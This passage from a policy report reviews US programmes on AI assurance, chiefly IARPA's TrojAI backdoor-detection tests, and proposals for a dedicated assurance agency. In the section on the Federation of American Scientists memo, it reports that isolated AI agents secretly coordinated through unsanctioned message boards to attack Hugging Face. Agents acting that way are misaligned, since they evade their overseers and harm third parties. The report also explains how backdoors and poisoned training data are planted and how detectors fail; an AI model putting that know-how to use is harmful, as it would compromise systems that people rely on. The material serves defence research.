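AIQ addresses a broader problem: even without an attacker, it is hard to predict how a model will perform on untested questions. According to DARPA's *AIQ*, developers mostly test AI systems with quizzes like those people take, but a model that answers a question correctly may fail when someone rewords it. The programme tests whether mathematics, combined with better measurement, can guarantee when a model will or will not have a given ability.

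DARPA's call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), divides the problem into three levels. At the simplest level, researchers predict a model's results on specific held-back problems, aiming to come within 5% of the true test value. At the next, they do the same for whole classes of problems that require several skills. At the hardest, they work out from a model's design which kinds of problem it will suit, for instance whether Meta's Llama or Microsoft's Phi-2 would be better at logical reasoning.

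Careless scoring can make a model's abilities look less predictable than they are. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit sum right half the time, and a larger model gets each digit right 90% of the time. If only a fully correct sum counts and errors are independent, the score jumps from about 3% to 59%, although accuracy on each digit has less than doubled. In its call, DARPA blamed this kind of scoring for claims that new abilities suddenly emerge in large models.

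AIQ, like GARD, has separate teams for the mathematics and the testing. SRI International received $1,768,725 in May 2025, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025), which reprints the award notice. The software company Kitware has a $3.7 million contract to build a testing toolkit called MAGNET, according to its *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). DARPA planned two 18-month phases and is also working with NIST.

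The programme does not seem to have produced a general solution in its first year. Its manager, Shafto, still described evaluation as almost entirely empirical, with "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment", in *Combining theory and benchmarks*, a keynote talk at the machine-learning conference ICML. The abstract listed promising approaches among the talk's topics but gave no figures.

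Even if AIQ succeeds, its predictions may not help much against attackers. A correct prediction that a model will handle 98% of requests safely would help in planning ordinary use, but an attacker would look for requests among the other 2% and repeat them. A guarantee against attack has to cover the worst case rather than the average, as GARD's training objective does.

### SABER and testing in the field

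Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) investigates whether the attacks that researchers have demonstrated would work against military equipment in use. DARPA's announcement, *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), notes that most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and have access to the system. On a battlefield, weather, movement and lack of access could make the same attack fail. DARPA's *SABER* concludes that the real risks "remain largely unknown".

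DARPA is therefore building a red team, a group that acts as the enemy to find weaknesses. Programme manager Nathaniel Bastian argued in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that researchers had focused too much on the model itself. An attacker might instead interfere with the sensors, the communications or the data used to retrain the model. The red team has to gain access without being given passwords or model weights in advance.

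DARPA's call *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) describes a 24-month programme with two nine-month exercises. In one, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle, and in the other it tries to make helicopter-type drones fail their missions. Each exercise has four week-long experiments. DARPA scores the red team on how far it reduces the system's performance and how much time and money the attack takes, and wants this score to rise by 40% between the first experiment and the last.

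BAE Systems won a $3,888,370 award on 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026). If the 24 months started on that date, the ground-vehicle exercise would run from about June 2026 to February 2027.

SABER could provide the evidence from realistic conditions that GARD lacked, but its targets are for better attacks, and someone else will have to fix the weaknesses it finds. It also leaves out generative AI. Bastian reasoned that companies were already testing language models this way but paying little attention to older kinds of machine learning in military equipment. The results will therefore be little help in predicting how well a military agent based on a language model would withstand attacks.

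### CLARA and reasoning from rules

Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) aims to build systems that are easier to check from the start. It uses automated reasoning, in which software draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules, so that a person or another program can check each step. DARPA's *CLARA* criticises the common practice of attaching such software to a language model as an add-on, and proposes integrating the two closely.

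In a delivery robot with an attached checker, for example, a learned model might plan the whole route, and the checker might reject the route if it crossed a forbidden area. In an integrated system, the rules could shape the plan from the start, and the robot could give a chain of reasons for each turn. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* reports that teams must deliver open-source software to demonstrate their methods.

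DARPA issued the call for CLARA on 10 February 2026. It offers flexible "other transaction" agreements for a feasibility study and an optional proof of concept, according to Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks CLARA concepts*. DARPA (2026) later amended the call, moving the proposal deadline to 17 April and the planned start to 22 June. In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, presented at an information session for applicants, programme manager Grosof (2026) described the aim as creating new foundations and classed the work as basic research. Military use is therefore probably some years away.

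CLARA's approach could make mistakes in reasoning much easier to find, but its conclusions can be only as reliable as the facts it starts from. If a robot's vision system misclassifies a person as a shadow, valid reasoning can still lead the robot into that person's path. Integrated reasoning might catch some of these errors when they conflict with other information. For the rest, CLARA will depend on the kind of robust perception that GARD tried to develop.

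## IARPA's TrojAI programme on finding hidden backdoors

An attacker with access to a model's training can plant a weakness in it, whereas the attackers in GARD's tests had to search for weaknesses after training. In NIST's example, an attacker adds a few pictures to the training data of a traffic-sign classifier, showing stop signs with yellow squares on them but labelled "speed limit sign". The classifier learns to recognise ordinary stop signs but to classify any with a yellow square as speed limit signs. This is a backdoor, which IARPA calls a "trojan", and the yellow square is its trigger. Through its TrojAI programme, IARPA asked researchers to build software that detects whether a finished model contains a backdoor.

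Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor, because the attacker picks a trigger that rarely occurs by chance. IARPA's programme page, *TrojAI*, describes a system that distinguishes soldiers from civilians but treats anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. According to the page, IARPA concentrated on finished models because developers often train on public data too vast to check, or download someone else's model and adapt it, and a backdoor can survive the adaptation. The agency therefore assumed that whoever checks a model has the model itself but knows little about its training.

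IARPA issued its call for proposals in May 2019, and work started in 2020. According to IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), the agency planned a two-year effort and then expanded it. The second phase, from 2022, covered more kinds of AI and added research on removing backdoors. Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International led the four research teams, which included several universities.

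### How NIST ran the tests

NIST tested the detectors with help from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) states that the testers produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Reese was the programme manager, and the testers and the funded research teams wrote much of the report.

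In a typical round, NIST published one set of models with labels showing which had backdoors, and performers used it to develop their detectors. It kept a second set secret for scoring and a third in reserve to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the second through repeated attempts. Performers submitted their software as a self-contained package, which NIST ran on its own machines without a network connection. IARPA wanted an automatic method, so performers were not given the test models, which they could have inspected by hand. Scores went on a public leaderboard, which outside researchers could also enter.

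In the first rounds, the models classified artificial traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, and a coloured polygon triggered the backdoor. Later triggers worked only on one type of sign, in one position or in one colour. Some were filters that tinted the whole picture, so there was no patch to find. The programme moved to language tasks in 2021, object detection and malware detection in 2022, game-playing agents in 2023 and large language models in 2024. The published training sets shrank from 1,000 models in June 2020 to 12 in the first large-language-model round, because a real buyer would have few examples to learn from.

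Fair tests were difficult to produce because a model without a backdoor can look as though it has one, either because it is badly trained and keeps confusing two signs or because it is sound but vulnerable to adversarial examples. The testers therefore required high accuracy and trained the models to resist adversarial examples where they reasonably could. They left 28,235 models out of the main datasets because the models either missed the accuracy criteria or were surplus. False alarms remained a problem throughout the programme.

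### What the scores mean

A detector gives each model a probability *p* of having a backdoor. In the early rounds, the main score was cross-entropy, the average over all models of:

−[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

Here *y* is 1 if the model has a backdoor and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores about 0.69, and the target was half of that, 0.345. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A detector that gives a clean model a 0.9 probability of having a backdoor scores 2.3 on that model, and one that gives 0.99 scores 4.6. Performers learned to avoid extreme answers and spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities.

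The programme later switched to the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) points out that AUC is an easier test than cross-entropy. A detector that gave every backdoored model 0.3 and every clean one 0.2 would have a perfect AUC, but its cross-entropy on an evenly split set would be 0.71, slightly worse than guessing.

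Neither score tells a buyer how many warnings will be false, since that depends on how common backdoors are. *Cassandra* (2020) describes a detector that led the leaderboard in a preliminary round. It found 96% of the backdoored models, and 99% of its warnings were correct. If half the test models had backdoors, its false-alarm rate was about 1%. With the same two rates, a detector that checked 10,000 models would produce these results:

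| Backdoored models among 10,000 | Found | False alarms | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,800 | 50 | 99% |
| 100 | 96 | 99 | 49% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 100 | 9% |

Warnings from a detector that found 90% of backdoors and had a 10% false-alarm rate would be much less reliable if backdoors were rare. If 10 out of 10,000 models had backdoors, the detector would give 9 correct warnings and 999 false ones.

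The last row is probably closest to current conditions. Reese and colleagues write that nobody has yet seen hidden triggers used in real attacks, and that tests of models from public repositories found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. An agency vetting one model for a critical job can investigate each false alarm, but a website that screens every upload would need a much lower false-alarm rate than most TrojAI detectors achieved.

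### Analysing the weights

One family of detectors examines a model's weights without running it. A simple version, from the University of California, San Diego, looks at the last layer of a classifier, where each possible answer has its own row of weights. A backdoor that works on any input has to send all kinds of images to the same answer, so that answer's row tends to have unusually large positive weights. The detector adds up each row and applies a statistical test for an outlier among the totals.

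Most performers instead trained a second model to recognise signs of tampering. They calculated summary figures for each layer, such as the average weight, the spread and the largest values, and gave these to a classifier along with the labels of the published models. The method in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* uses the weights themselves, combining the most informative ones in a weighted sum. Two networks can do the same calculation with their neurons in a different order, so the same position in each may hold unrelated weights. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them helps. On a set of small digit classifiers from another competition, Reese and colleagues report that sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87.

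Weight analysis is fast. In six of the seven rounds for which the report gives times, the International Computer Science Institute's detector checked all the models in less than an hour. But the approach needs labelled examples of similar models, and it becomes less reliable as models grow, because a backdoor in a large network can consist of many tiny changes to the weights. It also produces only a probability that a model has a backdoor, which gives an engineer little to investigate.

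### Reconstructing the trigger

The other family, trigger inversion, tries to work out what the trigger looks like. For an image classifier, a basic version searches for a small patch that changes many different images to the same answer *t*:

min over *m*, *p* of the average over *x* of *L*(*f*((1 − *m*)*x* + *mp*), *t*) + *λ*‖*m*‖

*x* is a clean image, *p* is now the pattern on the patch, and the mask *m* determines which pixels the patch covers. The loss *L* is small when the model *f* answers *t*. The last term penalises large patches, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The software repeats the search for every possible answer. If one answer needs a much smaller patch than the others, the model may have a backdoor.

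This takes a lot of computation. Purdue University and its partners cut scanning time by 62% to 99% with a method that concentrates on the answers for which the patch is shrinking fastest. Object detectors were even harder to scan because the software also has to consider many possible objects and locations. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, but the time limit was 10 minutes. The Purdue group's ODSCAN met the limit by quickly discarding unpromising combinations.

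The search can also find a trigger that nobody planted. A model that has mostly seen cows in fields may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a backdoor. One of the Purdue group's methods checks whether a suspicious patch just imitates the normal differences between two classes. This made one existing scanner 17% to 41% more accurate. But a buyer may want to know about natural weaknesses too.

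Text needs a different search because software cannot change a word slightly, as it can a pixel. The group's PICCOLO method represents an unknown trigger word as a set of probabilities across the vocabulary and adjusts them gradually. For large language models, the same researchers built BAIT, which looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. It tries each token (a word or part of a word) as the possible start of that response. If the model keeps continuing in the same way with unusually high probability, whatever the prompt, it has probably memorised a planted text.

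### Results by round

The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each family in selected rounds. The last column includes some related methods, such as one that measured how strongly each part of a game-playing agent's input affected its choices.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | – | 0.91 |
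| Image classification, February 2021 | – | 0.93 |
| Sentiment of text, March 2021 | – | 0.95 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | – | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
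| Large language models, April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

Both families did well in most rounds, but neither was reliably better. Most weight analysis failed in the 2023 object-detection round, which had more varied data and model designs than the previous round. The network-traffic round was hard for both families.

These scores apply to detectors that teams had tuned for each round. When the testers ran detectors from three image-classification rounds on models from the other two, many did poorly. Arm's team, for example, did well in the December 2020 round but badly on models from the rounds before and after it. Some of Peraton's later detectors worked across more rounds. NIST warned on its leaderboard pages that the results did not indicate a detector's general quality.

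The perfect score on large language models is weaker evidence than it looks. The hidden test set had only 12 models, and their outputs revealed the backdoors because the testers had trained the models on fixed trigger phrases and fixed responses. Given the word "mercury", for instance, one model always completed its trigger phrase with "laboratory thermometer". BAIT also averaged 0.98 in its developers' own experiments on 125 models, but those backdoors had fixed responses too.

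The testers then ran the four detectors that had scored perfectly on models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. The results varied widely, and in the worst case a detector did no better than guessing. A backdoor that sometimes fails could still be useful to an attacker who can try it repeatedly. Results were more encouraging in an earlier question-answering round, where the median drop in AUC on models with weaker backdoors was less than 0.05.

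For a later round, the testers planted backdoors with no fixed response. One model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised a made-up product, often one it had not seen in training. Such a model would contain much less memorised text for a search to find. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved "security crisis", partly because an attacker could use an abstract idea or the context of a conversation as a trigger.

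### Removing a backdoor

Since large models are expensive to replace, IARPA also asked performers to repair them. NIST scored the repairs by "fidelity", the proportional fall in the trigger's success rate multiplied by the share of normal performance that remains. If a repair cuts the success rate from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

SRI's best method scored above 0.9 on image classifiers. On large language models, the best entry in a leaderboard snapshot from late 2024 scored 0.52, and triggers still worked about 66% of the time. Another entry reduced this to about 41%, but the repaired models scored only 25% on a general-knowledge test with four options per question, the same as guessing. Reese told AFCEA, a defence electronics association, that training a smaller model to imitate the suspect one was a "pretty reliable" way to remove some triggers.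 But the final report describes complete removal as unsolved, because a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains.

### Who set the goal and who kept the score

IARPA, a mission agency, chose the problem to meet the needs of intelligence agencies that use models built by others. NIST, a standards body, built the test models and scored the detectors, which made it harder for the research teams to overstate their results. In the February 2021 round, three early entries from Peraton's team did very well on the published models but poorly on the hidden ones, and the team's next entry narrowed the gap. Results on the reserve set gave no sign that teams had tuned their detectors to the hidden test. *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), a notice from the testers, reported the same for the first full round, in which several teams met the target on the reserve set.

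NIST could also change the tests when it found a flaw, as it did with the predictable trigger phrases. But because one group of testers designed all the backdoors, detectors could learn that group's habits, and a good score is weak evidence that a detector would find kinds of backdoor the testers never tried. Training the models also took a lot of computing time. Even a simple image classifier could take 5 to 10 hours on a high-end graphics processor, which helps explain why the test sets for large language models were so small.

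NIST released datasets that researchers outside the programme have used, although fewer outsiders took part than IARPA had hoped. Reese hoped that the methods would lead to a commercial "antivirus" for AI models. The final report names no agency that has adopted a detector for routine use. It recommends that organisations have a dedicated red team or a certification body test AI models before using them in critical systems.

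## Proposals for a dedicated AI assurance agency

TrojAI, like XAI and GARD, ended after a few years with some of its hardest problems unsolved. Since early 2025, several American think tanks have asked the government to fund this kind of research on a larger scale, and some want a permanent body to lead it. No detailed proposal seems to exist for a stand-alone ARPA for AI assurance, with its own law, budget and programme managers. Most plans would add programmes to existing agencies. The Institute for Progress, an innovation-policy think tank in Washington, comes closest to proposing a new agency with its plan for an office run jointly by the Defense and Commerce departments.

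### The Federation of American Scientists memo

The Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy organisation, published its main memo on the subject on 10 June 2025, about six weeks before the AI Action Plan. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) argued that companies will fix failures that lose them customers or expose them to lawsuits, such as a chatbot that gives poor service or a self-driving car that crashes, but have less reason to work on problems that are expensive or slow to solve, or that are nobody's clear responsibility.

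Kraprayoon gave three examples. Large models acquire abilities that researchers cannot predict, and finding out why takes costly basic research with little immediate commercial return. Securing chips and data centres against foreign governments is likely to take years, and companies may not coordinate the work unless they see demand for it. Groups of AI agents can cause harm that no single company is clearly liable for. If one firm's purchasing agent and another's sales agent together cause a loss, the firms may not think it worth paying to prevent another.

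To address these gaps, Kraprayoon wanted research on evaluating models, protecting their weights and the hardware they run on, and measuring and securing agents. The memo does not name interpretability or adversarial robustness among its priorities. The warning that agents might coordinate out of human sight now looks well judged. The Federation of American Scientists reports in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) that in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another used unsanctioned message boards to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

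Kraprayoon recommended that the White House's science office and NSF write the priorities into the government's AI research strategy and the forthcoming Action Plan, and publish a survey of progress every year. He also recommended that other agencies explain what they could contribute. DARPA's Information Innovation Office, for example, could design secure ways for AI agents to interact.

The Federation of American Scientists plan's central recommendation was a research consortium led jointly by DARPA and NSF. The government would pay for staff and set the direction. AI companies would contribute engineers, computing credits and access to their models, and universities would provide researchers and facilities. The consortium would use "other transactions" to avoid ordinary procurement rules. Companies could commercialize the results, while the government would have unlimited rights to use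 them for its own purposes.

Outside the consortium, the type of funding would depend on how mature a technology was. NSF could support early ideas through its fast-grant schemes, and DARPA and IARPA could run riskier programmes for national security. Some goals are easier to define in advance, such as a secure computing cluster big enough to train a large model. For these, the government could make an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product that meets a stated standard once it exists.

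The last recommendation was an NSF fellowship costing about $40 million a year, including the grants its fellows would award. Some fellows would be doctoral students and postdocs doing research. Others would manage fast grants for a fixed term, and the best of them could later become programme managers at NSF or DARPA.

Kraprayoon did not estimate the consortium's cost. According to the memo, agencies could start without new money by moving 5–10% of their AI research funds to assurance and security and running the fellowship as a pilot for $5 million to $10 million. That would leave less money for other AI research. Joining would be voluntary for companies. Members would get early access to results and have government-funded researchers work on their problems, but they would have to let outsiders study their most valuable models. The memo has no alternative plan if the leading companies refuse.

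### Interpretability programmes in existing agencies

Three months earlier, when the White House asked for ideas for the Action Plan, the Institute for Progress (2025) had proposed a more ambitious interpretability project, on the scale of the Human Genome Project, to map how AI models process information. Defence agencies could coordinate it, since they need to trust their own systems and understand those of their adversaries. Military and intelligence users would first write "target product profiles" specifying the kind of interpretability they wanted. The government would then offer prizes for new techniques and commit to buying solutions that met the criteria.

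A profile might call for a tool that finds a planted backdoor within a day and raises at most one false alarm per thousand clean models. Fixing the test in advance would avoid a weakness of XAI, whose teams at first chose their own problems and experiments. The comparison with the genome is less convincing, because geneticists knew what a complete sequence would look like and could count how much remained, while interpretability researchers have no agreed description of a finished map.

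A second memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, argues that the work is urgent because AI companies expected that they would need 5 to 10 years to reliably understand how their models work internally, while some forecasters expected AI with human-level general abilities as early as 2027. The memo recommends grants and prizes through DARPA and NSF, and tax credits for companies that do interpretability research. It also proposes agreements under which agencies, companies and specialist research groups would work together to attack models and fix the weaknesses they found.

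Finally, the memo recommends that federal agencies prefer interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes uses. This would give developers a commercial motive that research grants do not provide. But officials would need a way to rank systems by how interpretable they are, which the memo concedes is difficult at present. Experience with XAI also suggests that if agencies rewarded explanations that sounded convincing, they might buy systems whose explanations had little to do with their behaviour.

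The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, also wanted existing agencies to fund high-risk work on robustness and interpretability. CNAS's *Securing America’s AI Future* (2025) estimates that American firms invested $109.1 billion in AI in 2024. It recommends that public money go to research that companies have no commercial reason to prioritise or publish, because a company may solve a safety problem and keep the solution to itself. CNAS also asked NSF to expand the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers outside the big companies access to computing power.

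Computing power is of limited use to interpretability researchers who cannot inspect models' internals. In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) complained that the American AI industry blocks this access. They pointed to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared system for securely studying models' internal computations, as a better arrangement.

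Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, made a narrower case for ARPA-style programmes, based on the difficulty of keeping backdoors out of large models. Anthropic researchers had found that about 250 malicious documents, or some 287,000 tokens, were enough to plant a backdoor in models of several sizes. If a developer trained a model on 100 trillion tokens and filtered out 99.9% of the malicious text, an attacker would have to supply 1,000 times as much, or about 287 million tokens. That is about 0.0003% of the training data. The calculation assumes that the filter never removes harmless text. If it wrongly removed 1%, the developer would lose a trillion tokens of good data.

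Banerjee and Aarne recommended that existing ARPAs find three new programme managers. One would continue TrojAI's work through contests in which one team tampers with models and another tries to detect the tampering. A second would look for ways to protect the computers that train and run leading models. The third would work on AI control in the narrower sense that safety researchers use. A control system might monitor what a model does, limit the information it can see, or require several independent models to agree before any high-stakes action.

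The proposal suggested a San Francisco Bay Area office and part-time posts for programme managers to attract better candidates. It gave no budget and did not choose a host agency, but listed DARPA, IARPA, the homeland security agency HSARPA and the British agency ARIA as examples.

### A joint AI Security Office

The proposal closest to a new agency is the AI Security Office in *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*. The essay appeared in August 2025, shortly after the Action Plan, in *The Launch Sequence*, the Institute for Progress' collection of proposed AI projects. A "sleeper agent" here is a model with a backdoor, whether an attacker planted it or it arose by accident. The Institute for Progress thought TrojAI had addressed the right problem, but on too small a scale and without working closely with the companies that build leading models.

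The office would begin with a $250 million pilot. By comparison, the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in the 2024 fiscal year. Red teams would try to corrupt AI companies' training data and finished models, while blue teams tested existing defences for gaps. The office would have fewer than 200 full-time staff and spend roughly 80% of its money on outside work. If the pilot succeeded, Congress could expand it into a multi-year programme costing billions of dollars.

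The Secretaries of Defense and Commerce would sign an agreement creating the office and choose its director. A deputy from DARPA would select the performers, and a deputy from Commerce would deal with AI companies and standards bodies. The two deputies could appoint an interim director, so work could start before the Senate confirmed a permanent one. The office could use other transaction agreements and prizes, and it would have a branch in Silicon Valley for people unwilling to move east.

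An important difference between the AI Security Office and an ARPA is who approves projects. A DARPA programme needs approval from only two people, both of whom work at the agency. At the AI Security Office, three senior officials (the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the director of NIST and a deputy national security adviser) would meet once a quarter to vote on new projects and on moving money between projects. A manager who wanted to drop a failing team and fund a better one might therefore wait up to three months, even though being able to do this quickly is one of the main attractions of the ARPA model.

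The agreement between the departments would save time because Congress would not have to pass a law first. It would also make the office easier to close, since later secretaries could presumably end the agreement.

### A larger testing centre

Other proposals would build on the NIST centre. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* recommends turning what was then CAISI into a much larger "CAISI+". CAISI+ would test leading models for dangerous abilities, warn the president directly about AI emergencies, and research alignment, control and security. CAISI's budget in mid-2025 was $10 million a year. CAISI+ would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, for a total of $490 million to $1.05 billion over its first five years.

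Much of the setup cost would go on security. To study a model's internal workings, the centre would need a copy of its weights, and holding copies from several companies would make it an obvious target for foreign spies. The memo proposes a computing facility with no connection to outside networks, built to withstand attacks by the most capable governments. The facility would not need to be large. The memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, whereas Meta used 16,000 to train one of its Llama models. But no existing data centre or AI laboratory is secure enough, according to researchers the memo cites, so the government would have to do new security research before it could finish the facility.

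CAISI+ would recruit 80 to 150 technical staff, with faster hiring and higher pay than most of the civil service. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would review the centre after three years, and the National Academies would assess its scientific work. No other plan is as specific about outside evaluation.

In a 2026 report on companies' use of AI to automate their own research, the Institute for Progress asked Congress to give the centre at least $84 million a year. It also wanted DARPA and NSF to start programmes on verification technology, which would help outsiders check how companies and countries are using AI hardware. Under this plan, a permanent centre would do the testing and temporary programmes would do the research. The report does not recommend a new ARPA.

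The government could also pay existing research centres to do the testing. In 2026, a Federation of American Scientists fellow proposed modelling this on FedRAMP, the government's security-approval scheme for cloud services, in which independent assessors examine a service and federal officials make the final decision. Four federally funded research centres, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would test models against classified standards for hacking ability. Their contracts restrict outside work, so AI developers could not gain influence by funding them. The proposal estimates a cost of $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, and suggests that the Department of Defense pay. The centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, but they would be asked to assess models rather than invent better methods.

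Proposals involving the Department of Energy also concentrate on oversight. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes requiring the leaders of the top AI companies to cooperate on a joint venture overseen by officials at the Department of Energy or a civilian agency such as NIST. CircleID's *US Senators Push for Federal Oversight of Advanced AI Systems* reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal planned a bill to create an evaluation programme in the same department. Developers of high-risk models would have to submit safety data before deploying them. Compulsion would address the problem of access more directly than Kraprayoon's consortium, but companies would probably fight it harder.

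The Foundation for American Innovation and the senators thus start from a different view of what is missing. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026) also does. It recommends an independent institution to analyse how to govern AI, modelled on RAND's role in nuclear strategy. The paper also criticises the way different communities in the field use "AI safety" to mean at least four different things.

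### How the plans compare

The four plans with the most detail on research differ mainly in who would be in charge and how much new money they would need.

| Plan | Host | Cost | Staff and contracts | Research | Route to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research consortium (Kraprayoon) | DARPA and NSF | $40 million a year for fellowships; no figure for the consortium | Fixed-term grant managers; other transactions and prizes | Evaluation, hardware security, agents | Member companies get early access to results |
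| Three new programmes (Banerjee and Aarne) | Existing ARPAs | No figure | Part-time managers; staff on loan from companies | Backdoors, infrastructure security, AI control | Joint work with AI developers |
| AI Security Office (Institute for Progress) | Defense and Commerce | $250 million for the pilot | Under 200 staff; other transactions and prizes | Sleeper agents, then AI security in general | Shared tools for AI developers |
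| CAISI+ (Federation of American Scientists) | NIST | $155–275 million to set up, then $67–155 million a year | 80–150 technical staff; special hiring powers | Evaluation, alignment, control, security | Benchmarks for industry; warnings to the president |

All four plans depend on help from AI companies, and none would pay for enough computing power to train a leading model independently. The plans are also rather vague about who would use the research. DARPA's managers look for a specific user, but these plans mostly refer to AI companies in general, and a company may ignore a tool that slows its work or reveals flaws in its product.

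Several of the plans involve the same people, so their similarity is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Kraprayoon and Aarne both worked with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank concerned with the security risks of advanced AI. The institute lists both *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* and the CAISI+ memo, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, on its website.

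### What happened to other copies of DARPA

Congress has copied DARPA several times, with mixed results. In an early attempt, the Homeland Security Act of 2002 created HSARPA within the science directorate of the new Department of Homeland Security and authorised a $500 million research fund for 2003. But an authorisation only permits Congress to provide money later. HSARPA's director also answers to the head of the directorate, who has other research to fund.

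ARPA-E, the energy agency, has the best-studied record, though it started slowly. Congress authorised it in August 2007 but did not give it a large budget until February 2009, when the economic stimulus law provided $400 million. It announced its first awards that October. Its director reports to the energy secretary, so the department's older research offices have no authority over it. President Trump's first administration repeatedly proposed closing ARPA-E, but Congress kept it going.

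The National Academies reviewed ARPA-E in 2017 and found no sign that it was failing or needed reform. About a quarter of its project teams had attracted further funding, though the reviewers thought it too early to expect large changes in the energy system. Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020) compared 25 start-ups that ARPA-E had funded in 2010 with similar clean-technology start-ups. The ARPA-E group produced more patents, but its commercial success was not significantly different.

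ARPA-H, for health research, received $1 billion in March 2022, although President Biden had originally asked for $6.5 billion. The administration placed it within the National Institutes of Health, the main funder of American medical research, but had its director report to the health secretary to protect its independence. The first director took office that October, and the first research programme followed in May 2023, 14 months after the funding. Congress authorised ARPA-I, for transport infrastructure, in November 2021 but gave it only $3.2 million about a year later, less than DARPA's contract with Kitware for AIQ's testing software.

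Generous early funding therefore seems to matter more than the name or the founding law, and a willing buyer matters too. The armed services can buy what DARPA develops, but the Department of Energy does not buy most of the country's power plants, so ARPA-E's inventions have to compete for other buyers, who may not want them. An AI assurance agency would be somewhere in between. Federal departments could require its tools when they buy AI systems, as the interpretability memo suggests, but most AI is sold to companies and consumers. Even TrojAI, which had intelligence agencies as natural customers, ended without a published example of routine use.

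### The case for a new body

A dedicated agency is worth considering because an AI assurance programme that has to compete with missile and microchip research for DARPA's attention may never get the resources it needs. In a statement supporting *The Launch Sequence*, Kathleen Fisher, then head of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, said that research on making AI guardrails trustworthy "must go much faster than it has been". A separate agency could also protect its budget more easily and study civilian systems that matter little to the military.

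The need for continuity favours a testing centre with permanent staff, such as CAISI+, over a new ARPA. Detectors that work on one generation of models may fail on the next, so somebody has to keep the test sets and expertise up to date. A new ARPA would lose institutional memory through staff turnover, just as DARPA does. The testing centre could pass problems it cannot solve to a temporary research programme.

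The strongest objection to a new agency is delay. If Congress had authorised one in July 2025 and it took as long as ARPA-E did to make its first awards, those awards would come in September 2027. Companies release several generations of models in that time. The Action Plan instead called for a programme led by DARPA, and less than a year later DARPA (2026) set out plans for AI Forge, with NSF and CAISI as partners. A new agency would also have to find technical staff, and according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, even average AI specialists earn far more than the federal maximum of about $250,000. Spending most of the budget on outside teams would help, but the agency would still need managers able to judge their work.

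Using existing agencies also carries risks. In the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *IAPS Researchers React*, written just after the Action Plan, Jenny Marron warned that government-wide budget and staff cuts could make the plan hard to carry out. Two colleagues pointed out that no law guaranteed CAISI's existence, which had been in doubt only weeks before. Congress could give the centre a legal basis and more money, which would be quicker and simpler than designing a new agency.

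AI Forge also does much of the work a new agency might have done. Like Kraprayoon's consortium, it brings together DARPA, NSF, universities and AI companies, and its research now covers AI assurance as well as interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, according to its GovSignals page. Hardware security is not one of its four main subjects, although Kraprayoon and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy consider it a priority. However, the Institute for Progress noted that DARPA's Microsystems Technology Office already had several relevant projects, so the government could expand that work without creating another agency.

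## The 2025 AI Action Plan's call for a DARPA-led programme

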